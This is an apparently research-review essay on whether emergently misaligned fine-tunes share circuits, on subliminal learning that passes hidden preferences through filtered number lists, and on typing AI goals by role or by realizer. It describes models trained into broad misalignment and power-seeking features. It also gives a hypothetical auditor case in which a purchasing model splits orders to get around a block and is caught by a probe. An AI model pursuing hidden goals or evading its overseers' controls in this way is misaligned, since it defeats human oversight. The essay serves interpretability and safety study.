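Two models could have the same direction in their activations but write to it with different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for misalignment in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The models were trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports recommendations, respectively. On 168 questions outside those domains, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

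They first computed a misalignment direction for each model and chose layer 23, where all three models had shifted clearly towards their directions. They then took the 368 heads in the earlier layers one at a time, put each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the base model, and measured how far this moved the base model's activations at layer 23 towards that fine-tuned model's misalignment direction.

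Three heads appeared in the top five of all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. If each model's top five had been drawn at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.0009. The draws aren't really random, because some heads in the base model may have more influence on layer 23 than others and would rank high after almost any fine-tuning. Each pair of models also shared seven of its top ten heads.

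To test whether the heads affect behaviour, they then had each fine-tuned model write answers with the outputs of its own top five heads replaced by the base model's.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | With its top five heads replaced | With random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

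The answers stayed coherent. In a fourth model, trained on good medical advice, replacing the medical model's five heads hardly changed its preference between aligned and misaligned answers. Most of the misalignment in the finance and sports models therefore depends on five heads. The medical model still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so other components must contribute to its misalignment.

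The last step asked whether the three shared heads do the same work. Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tune (the donor) to another (the target) and measured how much more probable the target found misaligned answers than aligned ones. This time the answers were fixed in advance. The target's preference is S with its own heads, S_base with the base model's and S_donor with the donor's, so the share of the original effect that the donor restores is

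(S_donor − S_base) / (S − S_base).

The finance model's average preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the base model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical heads therefore restored about 0.07 of the 0.12 drop, or 58%. Averaging question by question, Haseeb and Tahir report 59%, the lowest of the six transfers. The highest was 119%, for sports heads in the medical model.

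In the medical model, all three sets of heads had nearly the same effect, between 0.055 and 0.058, although the finance and sports heads had nearly twice that effect in their own models. A head's effect thus depends on the rest of the network, which processes its output. Haseeb and Tahir conclude that the heads are partly interchangeable but don't claim that they carry out identical computations. The evidence is weak in places because these transfers used nine questions, the medical model generated all the fixed answers, and all three fine-tunes used the same random seed.

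### Updates to one starting point

Nadaf points out that these fine-tunes share a base model, so Soligo and colleagues' results show convergence among updates to a common starting point. The activations of two fine-tunes have nearly the same coordinates, so researchers can compare their directions without the rotation that separately trained models need. Every fine-tune of Qwen2.5-3B also inherits the same head 1 of layer 21. If that head already influenced the style of the base model's output, several datasets could each have altered it even if networks don't generally tend to build such a head.

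Shapiro raised the same objection to comparing the brains of related species. But fine-tunes of the same model don't always agree, as the insecure-code and medical fine-tunes of Olmo show. The agreement among advice datasets is therefore some evidence that they require similar changes to the same model. We can infer little from it about models trained from scratch.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the persona account, on which fine-tuned models inherit a set of characters they learned to simulate during their first training. Later training makes one of these characters, the Assistant, the default. Insecure code given without warning fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards such characters. A character keeps its traits across topics, which would explain why the change spreads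 beyond code. If the user asks for flawed code for a course, a helpful assistant would write it too, so training on such examples need not shift the model.

To test this, Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), he kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped by 0.51 on average between pairs of domains, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008.

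This is consistent with the low cosines between code and advice. Two datasets could push a model along different directions in a subspace they share, just as two directions in one plane can be perpendicular.

Nadaf then deleted the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the subspace to the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, so the structure already existed in that model. But deleting the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment may have removed the ability to play any bad character, not just the broad misalignment. Deleting it after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misaligned answers, so other parts of the network sustain the behaviour once it exists.

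One of Nadaf's results fits the persona account poorly. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues had found less misalignment with the educational version than with insecure code. Nadaf does find the expected small difference in the first training step, but it doesn't appear in what the models write by the end of training.

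Nadaf studied a model that had already been through assistant training, so he can't tell whether the persona came from pretraining or from assistant training. Drake and Eberstadt studied the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, before assistant training, and could already tell misaligned from aligned answers by their position along the persona direction. Steering the base model along that direction mostly made it incoherent. When they added the direction to the assistant version, 2.83% of answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The base model thus seems to represent the persona without being able to express it well.

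Whether fine-tuning activates the persona also depends on how much of the network it can change. Training on the same insecure code with LoRA made 3.4% of the assistant version's answers misaligned, while training all the weights made 0.3% misaligned and moved the activations slightly away from the persona. When Drake and Eberstadt raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 64, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. They propose that a small update can't build a separate circuit for writing flawed code, so it relies on a character who would write it, whereas a large update can build the circuit. The effect appeared only in the 32-billion-weight model, not in the 7- or 14-billion-weight versions. Training all the weights on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, at a rate of about 22%.

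### Models with different ancestors

On the persona account, each independently trained base model would have had to learn its own set of personas, which makes comparing such models interesting. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained four small models from different companies on the same insecure code: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B. Syed measured how many of 115 answers contained unsolicited code or references to insecure coding, which is a symptom of this training but isn't harmful in itself.

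Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. Random and perpendicular directions did much less in three of the four models, and Gemma was borderline. Syed then fitted a linear map between each pair of models' activations and used it to translate the direction from one model to the other. In 6 of 12 cases, the translated direction reduced the count by 13 to 46 answers. But in each of those cases, at least one control direction did at least half as well, so the effect can't be attributed to the translated direction. The maps may be inaccurate, since Syed fitted them on only 115 prompts, far fewer than the number of dimensions in a model's activations. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that the four models represent misalignment differently.

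Vetter and colleagues compared models by the meaning of their features instead of their geometry. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful advice and used sparse autoencoders to find which features were stronger or weaker than in models trained on good advice. In all four, the stronger features included those for attempts to free a model from its rules, mocking sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. The weaker ones included features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

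Many of these features affected the models' behavior. Strengthening a single one in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning runs did, while random features did almost nothing. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment, and the researchers picked out candidates partly by looking for themes that earlier studies had reported. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that descriptions of features can sound convincing even for an untrained network. The intervention results are therefore more reliable evidence than the shared labels. They show that each model contains some features that can produce misalignment, but not that these features are the same across models.

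### Do the fine-tunes pass the four-part test?

A shared rate of misaligned answers isn't enough to meet the sameness condition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a model's misbehaviour carries over easily to new topics but much less to new tasks. For example, a model trained to be a bad tutor misbehaves mainly when asked to tutor, whatever the subject.

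Li and colleagues also found that the further a question was from the training examples, measured by the base model's activations, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. So two models trained on different data will misbehave on different questions, and a narrow set of test questions can miss the misbehaviour altogether. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), some countermeasures make a model look normal on general questions but leave it misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data.

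The insecure-code and advice fine-tunes therefore probably fail the sameness condition. They meet the difference condition more easily than most pairs in this field, because their directions are nearly perpendicular and removing one model's direction from the other can make the other model worse. As with the rewired ferrets, the differences in mechanism come with differences in function.

The advice models fine-tuned from the same base have the reverse problem. Two of Haseeb and Tahir's models, medical and sports, misbehaved almost equally often, which is some evidence that they share a function. But they also share their most important heads, and the heads of one largely work in the other. The heads they don't share might do different things, but nobody has shown this. On present evidence, these models fail the difference condition.

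Both cases seem to meet the relevance condition, because intervening on a model's own direction or heads reduces its misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt provide the measurement that was missing for the distinctness condition. Their whitened cosines were 0.75 to 0.84 between seeds of the code fine-tune and at most 0.30 between code and any other dataset, which suggests separate clusters rather than a continuous range. But they repeated only the code runs, so we don't know whether two seeds of a medical or sports fine-tune would be as similar.

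One could describe the behaviour more loosely, as "gives harmful answers to unrelated questions", and say that the insecure-code and medical models behave the same way. Bechtel and Mundale would then ask for an equally loose description of the mechanism, such as "strengthens features of bad characters", which also fits both models.

### A goal, a cluster of dispositions or a character

All of this treats emergent misalignment as a state that two models could share, but it isn't obvious what kind of state it is. It would be a goal only if it led the model to choose whatever actions brought about a certain outcome. Vetter and colleagues note that most of the features that induce misalignment involve the pursuit of power and control. Yet the evidence consists mostly of single answers to questions, and a model that writes "I want everyone to obey me" hasn't had to overcome any obstacle to bring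 that about.

Some results are direct evidence against the misaligned models having a goal. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each question, which left its meaning largely intact, and the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. An agent that wanted power probably wouldn't stop pursuing it because of a stray word. The models might still have a goal that is only activated unreliably, just as whether the maze network pursued cheese depended on where the cheese was. But the maze network still went to the cheese when researchers moved it, and no one has run a comparable test on the misaligned models.

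Perhaps broad misalignment is only a collection of separate dispositions, such as giving reckless advice, flattering dictators and breaking confidences, which the same training data tend to strengthen together. This fits the effects of task and distance well. It would also mean that "broadly misaligned" isn't a single kind in S1, and that the test has to be run on one disposition at a time. The fine-tunes on insecure code and on medical advice would then show different patterns of dispositions with partly different causes.

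The model could also be playing a character. The character would tie the dispositions together and may have goals of its own, but the model need not share them, just as an actor who plays a tyrant need not want to rule. Li and colleagues reject this reading because harmfulness fell with distance from the insecure-code examples in fine-tuned models, but not in ordinary models told to be evil. This difference holds on average over four models, but not for Olmo, where the correlation between harmfulness and distance was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. Their argument is strongest against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the Assistant with the same villain in every context. The model could still slip into a bad character more readily the more a question resembles its training data.

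*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that the harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, so that its answers become erratic whichever character it plays. To the extent that this is right, two misaligned models may have broken down in different ways rather than implemented the same goal differently. They would be like two stopped watches, one with a broken spring and the other with a flat battery, which no longer perform a common function.

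If the character reading is correct, fine-tuning mostly changes which character a model plays, and the machinery for playing characters comes from the base model. Fine-tunes of the same base would then share that machinery even if they play different characters, so they can't be a case of multiple realization at that level. Two base models trained from scratch could be, since each has to learn independently how to represent a reckless or domineering speaker. Vetter and colleagues found features with similar descriptions in their four models, while Syed couldn't transfer a direction from one model to another with any precision. Neither result settles whether the models use the same mechanism to play the same character.

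## A preference passed on through unrelated data

The misaligned models learned from flawed code or reckless advice, so a person reading their training data could see that something was wrong with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can also acquire a preference from data that seems unrelated to that preference, which they called *subliminal learning*.

In their main experiment, a *system prompt* (an instruction that comes before every conversation) tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls. The researchers show the teacher a few random numbers and ask it to continue the list. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the list begins 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, and the teacher adds 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They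 then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same base model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "owl" more often than it did before.

Other groups have reproduced the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained students on numbers from a cat-loving copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The original model named cats 2.0% of the time, and the students did so 67.7% of the time on average over six training runs. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without a preference. When the preference was for Donald Trump, the control student mentioned him in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of the Trump-preferring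 teacher did so in about 78%. But some preferences didn't transfer, and students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did.

The number lists contain no references to owls, so the preference must reach the student through some side effect on the teacher's numbers. Subliminal learning is therefore a possible test of whether two models implement a preference in the same way. If preferences pass this way only between models with the same internals, the training signal depends on how the teacher implements the preference. If they also pass between unrelated models, the implementations must have something in common.

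### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues argued that a student tends to follow its teacher if both started from the same weights, θ. Suppose that training the teacher to love owls moved its weights a small distance, to θ + Δ. Let J be the table of each weight's effect on each output when the input is a list of numbers. The teacher's outputs on number lists then differ from the student's initial outputs by about JΔ.

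The student's training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first step changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this step goes the same way as the teacher's, we multiply the two changes together:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, even though the inputs have nothing to do with owls. It points partly in the same direction unless the teacher's change had no effect on number lists.

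In a toy example, a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its output on number lists is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to love owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its output on number lists to 0.1. The student, another copy of the original model, is trained only to match this output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 0.05, and the student's liking for owls becomes 0.05, half the teacher's. If the student were a different model, in which the liking for owls was a − b, it would learn the numbers equally well through the same weight changes, but its liking for owls would stay at 0.

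In a real network, the current weights determine how each weight affects each output, so a shared starting point matters. Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on small networks that classify handwritten digits. According to Blank and colleagues, the teacher had three extra outputs that didn't stand for any digit. Students trained only to match those outputs classified more than 50% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

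The argument shows that shared weights are enough for transfer under certain conditions, but not that transfer requires them, since two models with different weights could happen to have similar side effects. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A teacher that prefers owls because of a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and the argument doesn't directly apply.

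### A vector hidden in the numbers

Blank and colleagues propose that the system prompt acts like a steering vector. They computed the teacher's vector by subtracting its average activations with a neutral prompt from those with the cat prompt, and the student's vector as the average change in its activations during fine-tuning. The two vectors were closely aligned, while the vectors of students trained on neutral numbers had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the teacher's.

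The vector also has a causal role. When the researchers removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher was writing numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. When they reset a trained student's activations along its own vector to the original model's values, more than half of the preference disappeared.

On this account, adding the cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student that is a copy of the same model can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. Adding the vector to the untrained Qwen model reduced its average prediction error on the teacher's numbers from 0.7273 to 0.6823, about a third of the improvement from the full system prompt.

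*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. The student networks had to match the teacher's internal state on only a few randomly chosen coordinates. Transfer largely disappeared only when they matched a single coordinate, and with 500 or more, their preference was close to the teacher's. One vector spread over many coordinates would produce this pattern, because even a small sample of coordinates would contain part of it.

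The account also explains why a different model might not acquire the preference. Its own cat direction would change its numbers in other ways, so learning that direction wouldn't help it predict the teacher's lists. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model along its own directions for ten traits, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same traits.

### Transfer between different models

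Blank and colleagues then trained students on numbers from a different model, using Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B in both directions. Qwen students named cats 1.2% of the time after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, compared with 2.0% for the untrained Qwen. For OLMo students of a Qwen teacher with the same preference, the rate was 1.7%, compared with 1.5% for the untrained OLMo. Preferences for dogs and tigers didn't transfer either. The preference for cats also didn't pass from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to four other sizes of Qwen2.5.

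*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar failure for a skill. A Qwen model that had learned to count letters passed on some of this ability to a copy of itself through answers to unrelated instructions. The ability did not pass to a Nemotron model, although Nemotron reached 80.9% accuracy when trained directly on letter counting.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of small training runs and reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo base models to prefer an animal, then trained students on number lists from those models. For each pair of models and each animal, they counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student.

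| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia-160M, same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia-160M, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo-1B, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo-1B, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
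| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the smallest of these shares is well above chance. Between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, 774 students beat every control. When Tang and colleagues randomly shuffled the student and control labels, the count was at most 229 in 95% of shuffles. They conclude that transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, data order, training text, size or architecture.

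"Starting weights" has two meanings here. Cloud and colleagues' student starts from the finished base model, while Tang and colleagues test the effect of sharing the random weights set before any training. Two Pythia models with the same random weights but different data order have already diverged by the time one teaches the other. Sharing the random weights still helped pass on the preference in Pythia, but it made no detectable difference in OLMo.

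### Do the results conflict?

The two groups used quite different set-ups:

| | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights | Base models with 160 million to about 1 billion weights |
| Source of the teacher's preference | System prompt | Fine-tuning on sentences about a favourite animal |
| Training runs between different models | A few, with one recipe | Thousands, with many recipes |
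| Measure | How often the student names the animal | Probability of the animal's name as the next word |
| Compared with | The untrained student model | Students trained on neutral numbers |

Blank and colleagues write that subliminal learning doesn't transfer between models, but Tang and colleagues found that it sometimes does. Both groups found that transfer within one model is far stronger, and Blank and colleagues' negative results are roughly what we would expect if transfer between models is weak and rare. They tried three animals in each direction. If each of these six attempts had the 14% chance of success that Tang and colleagues found between Pythia and OLMo, all six would fail about 40% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). This is only a rough guide, because the set-ups differ.

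Comparing the student with an untrained model could also hide a small effect. After training on numbers from a tiger-loving Qwen teacher, the OLMo student named tigers 6.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the untrained model. But training on any list of numbers might lower that rate. If neutral numbers had lowered it to 5%, then 6.2% would be a small gain. Feng and colleagues, who also used number lists, found weak transfer between different base models.

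Tang and colleagues found much more transfer between models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. In these experiments, the student writes ordinary text, and training moves its prediction for each next token towards the teacher's. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students with the same base model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

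Tang and colleagues kept animals out of the training text, but the student could still learn from the teacher's probabilities that "bear" was unusually likely. When they trained students on only the teacher's most likely tokens and left out the names of animals, transfer fell sharply within one model, and almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer between models therefore seems to depend on words that mean the same in both, not on similar side effects.

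In another variant, called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and researchers remove any answer that mentions what it prefers. The preference can then pass between different model families. According to Feng and colleagues, though, human readers and language models can often identify the preference from the filtered answers, so this data isn't really unrelated either.

Number lists rule out most such hints, but two models trained on human text could still associate some of the same numbers with an animal, as people associate nine with cats. Tang and colleagues tested how much number frequencies matter within a single model. They replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher started a list with that number. Students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. If two models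 shared even a few such associations, a weak preference could pass between them even if their mechanisms were otherwise quite different. Nobody has tested whether this explains the transfer between Pythia and OLMo.

### When a model can't learn from its own copy

Transfer can fail even if teacher and student have the same internals. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a system prompt in only one of four models. Transfer also depends on the animal. Qwen students didn't acquire the preference when their teachers preferred raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and steering Qwen directly with the vectors for those animals didn't make it name them either.

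Small differences in training can determine whether a student picks up its teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change named cats 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 LoRA did so 87% of the time. Their explanation is that limiting how much the model can change favours simple solutions, and that the hidden preference may be one. In Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tunes on insecure code, broad misalignment likewise fell as the LoRA rank rose.

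Tang and colleagues also found that a model can be a good teacher and a poor student. They paired versions of Pythia-160M from several points in its original training. The version from step 85,000 passed a stronger preference to later versions than to a copy of itself, and it acquired little from any teacher. When students learned from probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but it acquired little from any of them.

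A failed transfer between two models is therefore informative only if the student can acquire the same preference from a copy of itself under the same training. Blank and colleagues' Qwen student can acquire a preference for cats this way. Ministral hardly learns from its own copy, so a failed transfer to it would be uninformative.

### Loving cats or thinking of cats

A student that names the owl as its favourite animal may have acquired a preference for owls, or it may just be more likely to mention owls when asked about animals. Experiments in which every teacher loves its animal can't distinguish these explanations. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated their animal.

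When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The cat-hating teacher's students had acquired cats as a topic but not the teacher's dislike of them. When asked which animal they hated, two of these three students almost never named cats, while the third did so 60% of the time.

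For at least some other traits, the numbers can pass on some of the teacher's attitude. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson chose it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%. Still, even the students of teachers that hated the trait gave it a higher probability than the original model did.

The student may also acquire a slightly different concept from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much students' probabilities rose for each of 30 related answers, such as 30 colours. A teacher that liked emerald raised its student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. In most of those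 cases, at least one of the answers that gained more was closely related to the teacher's, such as a colour of similar hue.

A preference in this narrow sense isn't yet a goal, because the student can name a favourite animal in one answer without overcoming any obstacle. Feng and colleagues noticed that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their teacher's animal in response to everyday requests, such as writing a short story. This fits better with a concept the student readily brings up than with a stable ranking of animals. Researchers could test for a goal by giving a student a choice with consequences, such as which of two wildlife charities should get a donation, and checking whether it still favours owls when that means giving up something else.

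### Side effects and the relevance condition

A teacher and a student with the same base model fail the four-part test. We can grant that they meet the sameness condition when the student has acquired the teacher's preference, and not just the topic. But they fail the difference condition, because nearly the same vector drives the preference in both, even though the system prompt produces it in the teacher and changed weights produce it in the student.

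When models have different bases, it is better to compare two teachers. Tang and colleagues' procedure could give both a Pythia model and an OLMo model a strong preference for dogs. The two would then meet the sameness condition, at least on the questions that measure the preference. Whether the preference then passes from one model to the other would be evidence about the difference condition.

Transfer between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was rare and weak, which suggests that their mechanisms differ in more than coordinates. If one model were just a rotated copy of another, its outputs would be the same, and under plain gradient descent it would learn exactly what the original learns. A preference should then pass to the copy as easily as to the original. The models must therefore differ in some way that a rotation can't undo, such as in how strongly a liking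 for dogs affects which numbers they write.

That difference probably fails the relevance condition. A preference for dogs makes a model choose dogs over other animals, and its effect on random numbers plays no part in that choice. Similarly, two watches of one design can tick at audibly different pitches, but the pitch has nothing to do with telling the time. Subliminal learning depends on a similar side effect. Successful transfer through numbers is evidence that two realizers share details that their common role doesn't require, at least once researchers have ruled out shared associations with particular numbers. A failed transfer shows that such details differ, but the parts that produce the preference could still be of the same kind.

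The distinctness condition counts against multiple realization among the Pythia models, because the differences appear between training runs of one design. Pythia and OLMo might differ in kind, but transfer rates can't show whether they do. Between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, 14% of students beat every control, close to the 19% between Pythia models that differed only in starting weights and data order. Researchers would need to find the vector for a preference in each model, intervene on it to check that it produces the preference, and compare the circuits that read it. No study has done this for a preference that two unrelated models share.

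## Typing AI goals by role or by realizer

Anyone who inspects AI systems has to decide what a finding about one model implies about another. Suppose a company uses a language model, A, to order office supplies. An auditor notices that A buys from a supplier, Alder, even when others are cheaper. When the auditor blocks large orders to Alder, A splits them into small ones. A has a goal in the sense used here, because it reaches the same outcome another way when the first way is blocked.

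The auditor then finds a direction v, scaled to length 1, in A's activations at a middle layer. If h is the list of these activations, v·h is about 3 when A is about to favour Alder and about 0 otherwise, so the auditor uses a probe that flags the goal whenever v·h is above 1.5. The auditor can also repair A by removing the component along v from its activations. This makes v·h zero, and A then buys from the cheapest supplier.

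Another company uses model B. The auditor gives A and B the same 200 ordinary orders, and they choose the same supplier every time. If they disagreed on 1.5% of ordinary orders, 200 matches in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can be fairly confident about how B handles ordinary orders. The auditor still doesn't know whether B would also split its orders if someone blocked the large ones, or whether A's probe and repair would work on B. The answers depend partly on whether "the goal of buying from Alder" is the same kind of state in both models.

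### The same role, so the same goal

The best reason to type goals by role is that one generalisation then covers many systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave in 1984. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict that the next digit will be another 1 from what the pedestrian saw, knows and wants to do. Someone who followed only the nerve signals and muscle contractions would miss this regularity, because people can learn the emergency number, notice a crash and press a key in many physically different ways.

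If B has the goal of buying from Alder, the auditor can reason about it in the same way. If B learns that it can no longer place large orders with Alder, it will look for another way to buy there, whatever its circuits are like. The same prediction applies to future models with this goal.

A more abstract argument treats multiple realizability as a by-product of how we describe systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts functional descriptions of a system into five levels, which include its behaviour and its computations. The hierarchy rests on supervenience (two systems can't differ at a higher level unless they also differ at a lower one), coarse-graining (leaving out detail) and multiple realizability. The paper is about consciousness, but we can apply the same ideas to goals.

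Let F be a function that takes a full description x of a network's mechanism and returns a coarser description F(x), such as "favours Alder". Supervenience guarantees that each mechanism has only one coarse description. Because F discards detail, many mechanisms usually share a coarse description. If x₁ and x₂ differ and F(x₁) = F(x₂), the coarse state has at least two realizers.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a different x isn't always a different kind of mechanism. Reordering a network's neurons, for example, changes x but leaves F(x) and the kind of mechanism the same. The argument also shows only what is possible, and training might only ever produce one of the possible mechanisms.

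A coarse description also has to be good enough to predict from. If T takes a network from one step to the next, there has to be a rule T′ for the coarse states such that

F(T(x)) = T′(F(x))

for every mechanism x. Suppose A and B both count as "favours Alder, large orders blocked", and A splits its order while B gives up. The same coarse state has then led to two different ones, so no rule T′ exists and the description needs more detail. Researchers can test for this by putting networks with the same coarse description in the same new situation. "Seeks the cheese" failed such a test in the maze network, whose choices also depended on distances.

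In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported evidence for a generalisation about the preferences of language models. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and modelled the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that these utilities became more alike across models as the models became larger and more capable. If this is right, the auditor has some reason to expect two large models to prefer the same things, even without looking inside either.

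Soon afterwards, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural attitudes language models express in surveys change with minor changes to the format of the questions. Unstable answers could make preferences seem to converge when they don't. Noise lowers the measured correlation between two models, roughly according to

r_measured = r_true × √(q₁q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of the variation in each model's answers that aren't noise. Suppose the true correlation is always 0.8. If q is 0.5 for small models and 0.9 for large ones, the measured correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.72, although the preferences are no more alike than before. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure how consistent each model is with itself and correct for it.

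It is also hard to decide how much of the role to count. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, notes that some functionalists define all mental states together, from one complete psychological theory. Humans and Martians then can't share any mental state unless the whole theory is true of both. Likewise, if the definition of A's goal includes everything the goal causes in A, one small difference in its effects would prevent B from sharing it. If the definition includes only "tends to buy from Alder", B shares the goal easily, but the auditor can't infer anything from it about blocked orders.

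The auditor therefore has to choose the effects that matter and check that B has them. The 200 ordinary orders aren't enough, because none of them put an obstacle in B's way. If B also gets around a few kinds of obstacle, the auditor can reasonably expect it to get around others.

Typing by role gives no reason to expect the probe or the repair to work on B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the internal signal that carries the content. Both models could represent Alder as the supplier to choose, but along different directions. The probe measures a vehicle in A and the repair acts on one, and B can share A's role without sharing that vehicle. A repair that works from outside the model, such as requiring a person to approve every order that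 isn't the cheapest, is more likely to carry over.

### Jade and the limits of a finding

Kim argues that multiple realization, which philosophers had used to defend psychology's independence from physics, actually undermines psychology as a unified science. He begins with jade, which is not one mineral but two, jadeite and nephrite:

1. People have examined millions of samples of jade, and every one was green. They conclude that jade is green.
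2. On checking the records, they discover that all the samples were jadeite.
3. The samples support "jadeite is green" but give no support to "nephrite is green".

"Jade is green" is therefore two separate claims, one about jadeite and one about nephrite. There is evidence for only one of them, so more green samples of that mineral don't make "jade is green" more credible as a law.

Rejecting this conclusion would make confirmation too easy. Every piece of jadeite is also "jadeite or chalk", so if we could generalise freely over such combinations, green jadeite would confirm that everything that is jadeite or chalk is green, and therefore that chalk is green.

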